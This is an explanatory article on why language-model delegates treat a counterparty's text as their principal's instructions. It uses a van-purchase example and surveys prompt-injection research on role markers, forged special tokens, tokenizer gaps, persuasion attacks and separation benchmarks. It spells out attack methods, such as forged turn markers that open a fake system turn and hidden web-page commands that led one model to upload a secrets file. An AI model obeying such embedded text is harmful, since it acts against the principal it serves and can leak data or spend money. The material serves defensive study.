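# Why language models mistake a counterparty's text for their principal's instructions

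## What it means to confuse a principal with a counterparty

A large language model is a program that continues a given text with likely words and, after further training, useful ones. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, web browsers and payment systems so that they can run errands for people as well as answer questions. On an errand, a model reads the customer's request and then the reply from the shop or the landlord, and sometimes it acts on the reply as though the customer had written it. When an attacker causes this mistake deliberately, security researchers call it prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) note in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that OWASP, a non-profit group that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language model applications.

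Suppose a woman wants a used van and hands the job to an assistant that runs on a language model. She tells it to write to sellers, answer their questions, bargain, and pay up to 9,000. The limit is secret, because a seller who learns it will ask for exactly that. One seller offers a suitable van at 9,900. His reply is a dozen lines long and mostly covers the mileage, the new clutch and the evenings when he is at home. But one line reads like a note from the buyer to her assistant, saying that her limit has gone up to 9,800 and the assistant should settle today. She didn't write it. If the assistant pays 9,800, it has let the seller set the buyer's budget.

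### Who may instruct the model

The buyer is the assistant's principal, a party whose instructions the model should act on. The company that runs the shopping service, usually called the operator, is also a principal. The seller is a counterparty, someone the model deals with but does not act for. The assistant is a delegate, a model that deals with others on a principal's behalf. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's public account of how its Claude models should behave, lists Anthropic, operators and users as principals. Its non-principals include an AI agent that negotiates against Claude for somebody else. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

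A principal's words have authority, the weight a text should carry as an instruction because of who wrote it. The model tells who wrote a text largely from its role, which is the text's label in the model's input. The roles are system (for whoever runs the service), user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies), reasoning (its working notes) and tool. Tool output is whatever a tool returns when the model calls it, such as a web page, a file or an email.

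System messages are meant to outrank user messages, which are meant to outrank tool output. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then system messages, the developer who built the application, the user, and finally defaults that context can override. Tool messages, and quoted text in anyone's message, have no authority, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that OpenAI had reorganised the rules around five values. The new text still has a chain of command, OpenAI's name for the order of authority, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier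 version and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. Anthropic ranks itself, operators and users roughly in that order, but says this is not a strict hierarchy, because operators cannot take certain protections away from users.

Models follow this order unevenly. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranking text conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Average compliance with the higher-ranking text was 84.6 per cent when a user contradicted the system message and 69.6 per cent when a tool output contradicted the user. The van seller's emailed instructions reach the model as a tool output, where compliance was lower.

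The seller could also reach the delegate through a live chat in which a developer puts the buyer's wishes in the system message and passes in the seller's lines as user messages. The 2025 Model Spec allows this, because it defines the user role to include both what end users type and other data that the model should see. The label that normally marks a principal is then attached to the counterparty's words. Role confusion means treating a text as if it came from a role other than its own. It is not quite the same as confusing a principal with a counterparty, because a model in this chat could read every role label correctly and still serve the wrong person.

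### The same text can be data or a request

A delegate confuses a counterparty with its principal when it gives the counterparty's text authority that no principal has granted. Acting on a counterparty's request is not always confusion, and a delegate that ignored every such request would be useless. The buyer told her delegate to answer the seller's questions, so when he asks which evening suits her for a viewing, it should pick one and reply.

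In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) write that "a message is not inherently an instruction or data." In their example, a system message forbids the assistant to share project details with outsiders, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new mail, the assistant should report what the email says. If the user has asked the assistant to respond to new mail, the same email contains a request that the assistant has to deal with, and that request conflicts with the system message.

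In their formal version, a message *m* in a context *C* has an instruction component, which may be empty, and a data component, and both depend on *m* and *C* together. Each instruction takes the rank of its source, in descending order from system to user, conversation history and tool. The model should follow every instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. An instruction conflicts if it contradicts a higher-ranked one or asks for an action outside the scope that higher-ranking principals authorised. In the van case, the buyer never thought to forbid notes about her budget in other people's emails, but a payment of 9,800 is outside what she authorised. The model should therefore not follow a line in the seller's email that asks for that payment, however much it sounds like her.

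The definition depends heavily on knowing the scope, which people describe loosely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well models keep track of scope, using 4,200 pairs of business emails. The bodies of the two emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which either claimed that a policy or earlier agreement already authorised the assistant to act or made an ordinary request. The assistant received each email under two user requests, one only to summarise it and the other to review it and reply. It should have sent nothing in the first case and a reply in the second.

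Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from late 2024, replied in more than 97 per cent of cases when the user wanted replies. When the user wanted only a summary, it still replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8 per cent of the neutral ones. The false claims added about four points, so the model mostly failed because it lost track of the user's request, not because it was deceived. The set-up may have encouraged this a little, since the system message permitted action in line with verifiable company policy and some neutral emails mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. But SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2 and 85.1 per cent respectively. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suspect that the training had targeted the typical wording of attacks, which these emails lacked, or had assumed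 that outside text never justifies an action.

They also ran two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, over the emails alone. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta trained them to spot attack vocabulary, so a filter trained differently might still learn to spot a claim of authority. But no filter could learn from the email alone whether the claim is true. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. If she has, a delegate that ignores that sentence fails its user.

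Developers of defences face the same difficulty. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a website that asks for a code it has just sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores all instructions in tool output can't get past that page. OpenAI's 2025 rules let a user delegate authority implicitly, as when someone asks a coding assistant for a new feature and expects it to respect the working instructions in the project's files. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that looks for injections, has a rule that clears content from any source named in the user's task, so instructions in Alice's email count as harmless if the task was to read Alice's email. That rule may be adequate when Alice is a colleague. In the van example, it would also clear the counterfeit note, because the buyer did ask her delegate to read the seller's mail. *The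 Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, has a better criterion, under which the label depends on "what the user authorized and which actions the system provides".

Delegated authority has limits too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a shop's assistant to follow a customer's written preferences on style but ignore them on substance. The preferences include a polite closing phrase and a demand that the assistant grant any shipping discount the customer requests. In the correct reply, the assistant uses the phrase but refuses free shipping. The van seller is in the customer's position. He may ask about viewing times, but he can't change the price ceiling.

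### Three failures behind one payment

Suppose the delegate does pay 9,800. The bank statement would look the same after any of three quite different failures.

One error is misattribution, in which the delegate takes the line for the buyer's own. If she had written it, paying would have been correct. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that injection generally works this way. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) covers a commercial case similar to the seller's trick, in which a service provider's text presents the provider's own wishes as the user's saved preferences, with nothing to authenticate the claim.

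Misranking is a different error, in which the delegate recognizes that the line came from the seller but still lets it override the ceiling.

In the remaining case, persuasion, the delegate knows that the seller is the seller and takes no orders from him, but his arguments sway it. He writes in his own name that another buyer is coming at five and that vans like this fetch 10,500, and the delegate concludes that its principal would rather pay more than lose the van. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian account for this using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which whether information flows properly depends on the norms of the setting. Those norms specify a sender, a receiver, a subject, a type of information and the condition under which it may pass. An attacker can falsify one of these, for instance by faking the sender, or leave them all true and influence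 the delegate's judgement of what is legitimate. Their example is an email that asks an assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming serves the user if the story is true, but the assistant has no evidence at that moment to tell whether it is.

Persuasion differs from confusion about who the principal is. Human agents fall for it too, and some of it is legitimate, since a good service record ought to move the delegate's offer within the ceiling. But the line is hard to draw. Suppose the seller writes, openly as himself, that the buyer told him by telephone she would go to 9,800. He has impersonated nobody and ordered nothing, but a delegate that believes him has let a counterparty change its instructions, which only a principal should be able to do. Since she may really have telephoned him, the delegate should ask her, as OpenAI's rules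 recommend whenever the origin of an instruction is unclear and the action could be costly.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Marking sources more clearly would help against misattribution but would do nothing about the buyer who is coming at five. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack in the tool-execution group to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". That label is too broad to help in choosing a remedy. A model's behaviour often doesn't identify the cause either. Ye and colleagues point out that when a model follows an instruction in spite of the instruction's role, it may have misperceived the role, or perceived it and disregarded the ranking. To separate such cases, researchers have to examine more than behaviour, as Kariyappa and Suh do by reading the reasoning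 that models write before they answer.

### Prompt injection and how researchers count it

An embedded instruction is an instruction inside text that the model was given only as material to work on. Many are innocent, such as a forwarded email that tells a colleague to ring the plumber. Prompt injection is the deliberate use of embedded instructions to make a model act against its principal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection as a problem of borrowed power, in which text enters the system as data and the system handles it as if it carried the user's authority. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has powers that an attacker lacks and uses them on the attacker's behalf. The buyer's delegate is in this position because it can access her bank account, although the van seller can't. Persuasion without any embedded instruction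 falls outside this definition of prompt injection, although Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the term to include it.

The usual measure of this confusion is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model followed the embedded instruction. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to send out a file of secrets, and counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded the file. One model, gpt-oss-20b, did so in 26 per cent of attempts and the others in 0 to 2 per cent. The rate depends on the attack as well as the model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured a rate under 1 per cent against one email assistant with a fixed set of attacks, and 96.7 per cent with a procedure that kept changing the surrounding context. A low rate shows that a model withstood the attacks tested, but is weak evidence that it would withstand others.

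Researchers have proposed three causes. The first is the design of the software, which joins all the messages into a single stream of text. Only special markers show who wrote what, and the model has to learn what they mean. The second is that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds and what it claims about itself, and a counterparty can imitate both. The third is that training has taught models to follow instructions far more thoroughly than it has taught them whose instructions to discount, so a model may recognise a counterparty and still comply.

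Some of the evidence on these causes comes from analysis of how developers build and train the models. In experiments, researchers have moved an instruction between roles or reworded it and recorded what the model did, measured models' internal states, and trained models on controlled data to see which signs of a text's source they learn. Others have tested working agents on inboxes and web pages and had delegates bargain in simulated conversations. People who have used delegates in practice have also reported on them.

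## Analysis of the design: one token stream, learned markers, unlabelled training text

### The van conversation as the model receives it

On the buyer's phone, the errand looks like a conversation, with her messages on one side, the assistant's on the other, and the seller's email in its own box. The model doesn't receive this layout. Before each reply, software uses a fixed format called a chat template to join the whole exchange into one string of text, which the model then continues. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put a screenshot of an ordinary chat next to the string that the model received for it. They point out that a model knows only what is in the string and what training has stored in its parameters. If someone deletes a turn from the string, the model has no record of it.

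In the van example, the string opens with a system marker, followed by the operator's instructions for a shopping assistant that can send email and make payments. A marker ends that part, and a user marker introduces the buyer's request, which includes the 9,000 limit. An assistant marker then introduces the model's short call to its email tool, and a tool marker introduces the seller's reply, which includes the mileage, the clutch, the evenings he is home and a line written to look like a note from the buyer. The string ends with a marker that closes the reply and another that opens a new assistant turn. Whatever the model writes next is its action, so if it writes a call to the payment tool for 9,800, the software makes the payment.

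The markers can stand very close together. The web page for *nanochat d24*, a small open chat model, shows a string in which the model adds up the price of some apples and oranges and calls a calculator halfway through a sentence. The calculator's answer, 6, appears between two markers before the sentence continues. Without the markers, a reader couldn't tell which characters the model wrote and which the calculator returned.

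A program called a tokenizer splits the string into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For each number, the model looks up a vector, a long list of values learned in training. The vector is the same every time the token occurs, so "Settle" has the same starting vector whether the buyer or the seller typed it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the starting vector in a conventional model holds no information about whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. The model has to learn in training to infer that from the surrounding text. Models also encode each token's position in the string, but a position doesn't identify an author.

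The surrounding text comes in through attention, the operation with which a model combines information from different places in the string. At each layer of the network, the model computes a new vector for a position as a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum into a trusted part and an untrusted part. In simplified notation, the new vector at position *c* is

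*h*(*c*) = Σ *a*(*c*, *j*) · *v*(*j*) over trusted positions *j* + Σ *a*(*c*, *j*) · *v*(*j*) over untrusted positions *j*

where *v*(*j*) is computed from the vector at position *j* and *a*(*c*, *j*) is the weight that position *c* gives it. At the end of the string, where the model is about to pay or not to pay, the buyer's words and the seller's words go into a single total. The weights on the seller's words may be small. They can't all be zero, though, because then the delegate would be unable to tell the buyer what he wrote.

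A role marker is one more token in this sum and can influence the model only in the same way. The tool marker may be two hundred tokens before the counterfeit note in a dozen-line email, and thousands of tokens before it on a web page. Ye and colleagues had to cut 90 per cent of their example product page to make the picture readable. Attention can reach back that far, but the model must have learned to attend to the marker. There are also closer clues to who wrote a line, such as how it sounds, and measurements inside models suggest that these can override the marker.

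### Typed markers and real ones

The seller could try typing the markers himself. If his email contained a forged end to the tool output and a forged start to a user turn, the text after them would appear where the buyer's words belong.

Role markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structural rather than linguistic meaning. Software should insert them only at real boundaries. According to Ye and colleagues, when someone types the same characters into a chat with Claude, the provider turns them into several ordinary tokens instead of the special token.

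Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much this precaution helps. The Qwen3 tokenizer can encode one twelve-character marker as either one special token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same text, so they look identical in a log of the conversation. The team took 400 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool output containing an attacker's instruction to use a harmful tool. They wrapped the instruction in forged markers that closed the tool output and opened a new system turn, and counted an attack as successful if the model called the attacker's tool. In another version, they replaced the markers with role labels in plain words. Because splitting a marker lengthens the input, they also ran a control that kept the special tokens and added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. The added tokens changed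 the success rate by less than two points.

| Model | Forged markers as special tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Role labels in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

On three of the four models, the typed imitation was far weaker than the real token, although the two inputs look identical to a human reader. The real token's effect comes from its vector. When the team kept Llama's input tokens the same but swapped the vectors at the marker positions for those of a different special token, the attack still succeeded in 96.1 per cent of cases. When they used the average of the six or so ordinary vectors instead, it succeeded in 58.4 per cent. Zhan and colleagues suggest that special tokens appear in post-training only where a new turn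 really begins, so their vectors come to signal a new source of instructions.

Qwen3-8B is an exception. It writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in that reasoning it often recognised the forged turn from its text alone. Suppressing the reasoning lowered the success rate of the typed imitation from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent. An earlier study had concluded from the same model that special tokens hardly matter, but the probability it measured was already close to 100 per cent, which left no room for a difference to show.

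Deployers who run such models themselves can choose how the tokenizer treats typed markers, and a common option turns them into ordinary tokens. This protects less than the table suggests, because it covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations don't declare the markers around tool calls and tool outputs, including those around the seller's email. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which 255 of the models used. A forged block built only from undeclared markers gained between 9.4 and 19.9 points when the tokenizer turned those markers into the real tokens.

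Attackers can also look for substitutes. With the option fully in force, the team tried between 115 and 133 alternative spellings of the markers on each model. The best one raised the attack success rate to 92.2 per cent on Llama, compared with 98.0 per cent without the defence, and to 70.4 per cent on GLM-4.5, compared with 72.0 per cent. On three of the models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector was close to the marker's, so these models still responded to similar tokens after the special ones were removed.

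The study covered open-weight models, and hosted services that accept only text may handle typed markers differently. But the van seller doesn't need a marker. As the table's last column shows, plain words alone swayed Llama in about half the cases, more often than split markers did.

### Separation by machine and separation by training

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Suppose a website lets visitors search for used vans, and pastes each visitor's search term into a command written in SQL, the language that databases run. A visitor can then type something that the database will run as a command, perhaps to list other customers' addresses. Engineers recognised this attack, SQL injection, in the 1990s. The fix is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the command with a blank where the search term belongs, and the database works out the structure of the command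 from that alone. The visitor's text arrives separately and can only fill the blank, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a search term.

Processors have a safeguard of the same kind. Programs keep their code and data in one memory, and attackers learned to overfill a data area so that the machine ran what they had put there. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* that all modern processors let a program's memory be marked as non-executable, which stops the hardware from running anything stored there, and that the major operating systems adopted this protection more than twenty years ago. It was one of several defences, and Pant and colleagues count about three decades from the discovery of the problem to a mature combination of them. Attackers got round non-executable memory by stringing together pieces of the program's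 own code, but the hardware still would not run the data in that memory, whatever it contained.

A role marker isn't a barrier of this sort, because no component of a language model refuses to act on text between tool markers. If the model discounts that text, it does so because of its training, and what it learned may not hold for text unlike the training examples. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security engineers against applying the remedy for SQL injection to prompt injection. In his example, a candidate hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve him. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that a designer can limit the damage but can't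 remove the confusion.

A further difference would remain even if somebody built the barrier. A parameterised query works because the programmer knows in advance that the blank holds a name and never a command. The buyer can't sort the seller's email that way, because she wants her delegate to act on some of it, such as his question about viewing times. A parameterised query also doesn't check whether the visitor's text is true, so if a seller enters a false mileage, even a properly built database will store it. Likewise, perfect separation of instructions from data would stop the seller from giving the delegate orders, but he could still lie about having a rival buyer.

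### Roles came late

Roles such as user and assistant began as a convenience. Ye and colleagues trace them to 2020, when people were learning to use GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it was given. Given the question "What is 1+1?", it might continue with "What is 2+2?", because lists of sums often go on like that. Users found that they got answers if they typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. This worked because the model had seen many transcripts, in which an answer follows a question, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web.

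ChatGPT turned the convention into software in 2022. The program inserted the markers, and users could no longer change them. Developers then added roles as they needed them. They introduced the tool role to return the results of simple function calls, and it later became the channel for everything an agent reads from outside. They added the reasoning role because they wanted working notes that could be long and full of false starts, but final answers that were short and clean, and it was hard to train one stretch of text to be both. Nobody planned these roles as a security system, and Ye and colleagues call role tags "a formatting trick that became the security architecture" of these models.

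A single model is also trained on the markers only late in its development. *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's report on an open model, says that the final chat template was introduced during supervised fine-tuning. The developers used example conversations to teach the model the system, user and assistant roles and the tokens that mark them. By that stage a model has read a very large amount of text without these markers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compiles the figures for two open models. Olmo 3 read about 6.1 trillion tokens before post-training and 45 billion during it, a ratio of about 135 to 1. For SmolLM3 the figures are 11.2 trillion and 37.5 billion, or about 300 to 1.

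Token counts are a poor guide to influence, however, because post-training comes last and changes a model's behaviour a great deal. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to do what it is told. They gave both versions of each model the same forged turns and measured how strongly each version favoured the attacker's tool. In all three models, the special tokens increased this preference more after tuning than before. Relatively little data was therefore enough to make the markers powerful.

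It is less clear that the same data teach a model to rely only on the markers. Ye and colleagues point out that role and style are perfectly correlated in ordinary training conversations. Text in the user role reads like a question or a request, and text in the reasoning role reads like analysis. A model that went by tone would therefore do as well on almost every example as one that went by the markers. To train out reliance on tone, developers have to write examples where tone and marker disagree, such as a web page worded like a customer's request, and score the model on whether it ignores the request. Otherwise, fine-tuning may leave the model relying on tone instead of role.

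The way training is scored also makes it harder for the model to learn who wrote a text. Developers normally compute the training error only on the model's own replies and reasoning, not on the user's words or a tool's output. So training corrects the model for misjudging the source of a text only when the mistake spoils a reply. If all the emails in its training conversations were harmless, a delegate that mistook the van seller for the buyer would usually have written an acceptable reply anyway.

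### Pretraining with source labels

Pretraining could in principle teach a model that it matters who is speaking, but the training text does little to teach this. A web page may carry a byline or a familiar layout, but the training procedure doesn't label the text with its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) note in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that people naturally adjust for the source of what they read, while language models process all text as equivalent samples, so they treat a joke about the head of Apple the same way as a biography of him.

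Gao and colleagues put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90 per cent of pretraining and left the addresses out for the last 10 per cent. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, did as well on average over ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. They could then steer the model by putting an address in front of a question. It answered 54.7 per cent of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no address, 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They trained each model only once, though they checked that results varied little between runs.

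The model had learned to use labels of origin, but it also responded to false ones. In one test the team made up an address for each kind of question, such as a fictitious quiz site, and the model's average rose by half a point, compared with a tenth of a point for the ordinary model. No document had ever come from those sites, so the improvement must have come from what the names suggested. This would be a weakness in a delegate, because a counterparty can type a label made of ordinary words, and the model then treats the claimed origin as the real one.

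How much a label helps depends on what it contains. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled, unreadable web addresses and model-assigned topics gave similar benefits, and concluded that labels work mainly by grouping documents that belong together. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that addresses help: training on 60 billion tokens with them matched training on 100 billion without. But it found no noticeable benefit from topic or quality labels.

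Training with labels can also weaken a model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages generated by formal grammars, found that models pretrained with labels became worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short stretch of it. Gao and colleagues found a related effect in a model that had addresses throughout its training, without the final unlabelled phase. When the addresses were missing, it scored 28.8 on a test of harder science questions, while an ordinary model scored 42.7. A delegate might benefit from the same dependence if it relied on a trustworthy label for who is speaking instead of guessing from the prose.

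Two experiments tested more directly whether models learn which sources to rely on. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models pretrained on invented facts stored far less of them when the training text also contained seven times as much junk. Adding a special token to the start of the useful documents, much like a domain name, reversed much of this loss. The models learned to store more from documents that began with the token, without being told what it meant.

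Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether such a lesson carries over to new material. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that gave famous people random code names. Each statement began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the second contradicted them. The team then trained the model further on new statements about other people, with no questions to show which were true. In an experiment repeated with 20 random seeds, the model absorbed more from the statements with the reliable tag. The effect was small, though it grew with the size of the model. On one test, however, the model did better on statements with a third tag it had never seen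 than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers were unsure why.

So a model can learn a source's reliability from data if the data contain a consistent sign of the source and some consequence of trusting it. Ordinary pretraining text rarely contains either. Even when a model recognises a label, it may not act on it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on false documents, each headed by a notice that it was made up to change the model's beliefs. When asked about such documents, the models easily recognised that the contents were false, but training on them still shifted the models' beliefs towards those contents, though less than training without the notice did.

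These experiments concern what models learn from documents during training. A conversation is different because the model has to track who wrote each part of a single text, so a model pretrained with source labels might not discount a seller's instructions there. Still, the experiments make it plausible that such a model would start with a better sense that authorship matters.

### Does a shared stream make confusion unavoidable?

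Pant and colleagues argue mathematically that some failures can't be ruled out. They consider an input made of a trusted text *s* followed by an untrusted text *u*, and look only at the model's consequential decisions, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. They require that these decisions may depend on what *u* means but not on how it is encoded, so if *u* and *u′* mean the same thing, the model must decide the same way after *s* and *u* as after *s* and *u′*.

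Their argument against a guarantee has three steps. Untrusted text enters the decision through the attention sum shown earlier. Inside that sum, the model can recover the source of a piece of text only from its internal vectors, and the best possible guess, when trusted and untrusted text are equally common, is wrong with probability

*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same vectors and 0 if they produce them equally often. With a distance of 0.9, for example, one guess in twenty would be wrong. Finally, there are endless ways to write the same message and training covers only a finite number of them, so good behaviour in training can't certify the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared stream can guarantee their requirement.

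The conclusion rules out only a guarantee, and a model without one may still behave well nearly all the time. The second step proves overlap only for the starting vectors, which is easy because a common word has the same vector everywhere. Between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the token types in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages. Overlap is an assumption for the vectors in later layers, which matter most because a model would use them to keep track of who wrote what. The evidence offered for this assumption is a set of measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the distance between the two kinds of text rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by the last. But system prompts and users' messages differ in subject and form as well as in source, so these figures can't show whether a marker alone would keep identical sentences apart.

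The requirement also differs from loyalty to a principal. A delegate that paid 9,800 every time, however the seller phrased his counterfeit note, would fully meet it. The researchers' own behavioural test put five kinds of injection to Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model. Both models refused every time, but the injections changed the length and wording of their replies, which shows that untrusted text reached the computation.

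*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no filter placed in front of a model can at once rewrite similar prompts in similar ways, leave safe prompts unchanged, and ensure that every output is safe. Roughly, a filter that does the first two must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the border of the unsafe region. The theorem covers only filters that rewrite prompts and must leave every safe one unchanged, so it doesn't apply to a system that may refuse a message or pass it to the buyer with a question.

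Most official statements agree that nobody should expect a complete cure for prompt injection, but that the risk can be reduced. David C thinks it "very possible" that it will never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection was, but he lists training and marking data among the measures that make attacks harder. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, compares injection with scams aimed at people and judges it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI expected that finding attacks with an automated attacker, then training against them, would materially reduce the risk. Neither statement gives a failure rate.

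The behaviour of existing models suggests that the design doesn't fully determine how often they make this mistake. Every model in the web-page test by Ye and colleagues, described earlier, read its input as a single stream, yet one uploaded the secrets file far more often than the others, so the difference must come from training or something else about the models. *LTBD* (2026) provides more controlled evidence. It describes a defence that freezes a model's parameters and trains only a few new marker tokens, which it places at the edges of trusted and untrusted text. The defence clearly outperformed others that leave the model unchanged and was competitive with defences that retrain it. If better markers alone can do that while the model still reads a single stream, part of the weakness lies in how the model has learned to interpret the usual markers.

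Changing the design isn't enough on its own either. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE, which gives data tokens their own starting vectors, as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. ASIDE lowered attack success but left it well above zero. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) goes further by labelling each token with its origin and building that label into the attention weights, so that it acts at every layer. A counterparty can't type this label, but the model still has to learn what it implies about trust, and the method includes a separate training stage for that.

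Pant and colleagues also exclude from their theorem systems in which a separate program makes the consequential decision. The van buyer's operator could add a few lines of ordinary code that reject any payment above 9,000, and the delegate then couldn't make a larger payment even if it mistook the seller for the buyer. David C recommends safeguards of this sort over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a stricter rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that has read a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. The delegate then couldn't pay at all once it had read the seller's email, and the buyer would have to approve the purchase herself.

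Code of this kind works well for payments because a program can compare two numbers. It is less effective at keeping the limit secret. The delegate needs the limit in its stream to bargain sensibly, and it also has to write to the seller. A program could block any email containing "9,000", but it would have trouble catching one that told the seller his asking price of 9,900 was only 900 too high.

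## Experiments that move the same instruction between channels

Researchers can test whether roles affect how a model responds to an instruction by placing the same instruction in the system message, the user's message or a tool's text and comparing what the model does. The wording stays the same, so it can't explain any difference in behavior. But moving the instruction usually changes other things too, such as how late it appears and which tools the model has available, and the better experiments control for those.

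### A score for separating instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues introduced a standard measure in a 2025 conference paper, which tested nine models from 2023 and 2024. They describe a model *g* as a function of two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Suppose the task is *s*, the data is *d*, and *x* is a short extra instruction. When *x* sits beside the task, the model should carry it out. When *x* sits in the data, the model should only process it. The separation score is the average difference between the model's behaviour in these two cases:

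sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *g*(…) is the probability distribution over possible replies, *D* measures how far apart two distributions are, and E averages over many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A program that only joined its two inputs end to end would process *s*, *x* and *d* in the same order both times, so it would score zero.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because a model has too many possible replies and some providers don't disclose probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore used a version based on counting. They chose extra instructions with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear by chance. In one case, the task is to judge whether a passage about a disappointing product launch is positive, negative or neutral, and the extra instruction asks for the name of a group of crows. A model that answers the question will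 almost certainly write "murder", which it would be unlikely to write if it only judged the passage. Among the cases in which the answer appeared when the question was beside the task, the score is the share in which it was absent when the question was in the data.

The SEP dataset has 9,160 cases. The researchers wrote 100 questions and 30 broad tasks by hand, then had GPT-4 expand the tasks into 300 narrower ones with texts to work on. They randomly put each question at the beginning or end of the surrounding text so that order would not favour either channel.

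With the task in the system message and the data in the user message, separation ranged from 13.3 per cent for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to 73.2 per cent for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent, meaning that in about four out of five cases where it answered the question as an instruction, it also answered it when it appeared in the data. Its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 56.6 per cent, and the smaller or older model also scored higher within the Gemma and Llama families. The researchers suspect that weaker models struggle to do two things at once, so they miss the question in the data rather than correctly ignoring it. Gemma-2B answered only 36.7 per cent of the questions even when they were given as instructions.

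Not all of the low scores reflect mistakes. None of these models had a separate input for data, so the researchers put the data in the user message, and developers train models to answer users. When the researchers told GPT-4 which part was the task and to follow nothing else, its score rose to 95.3 per cent. It still answered hundreds of stray questions, and it may have had an advantage because it wrote much of the dataset. For the seven open models, the best prompts raised the average score from 37.5 to 52.6 per cent. Fine-tuning raised it to 95.5 per cent, but the tuned models answered only 50.0 per cent of the questions they should have answered, down from 67.8 per cent.

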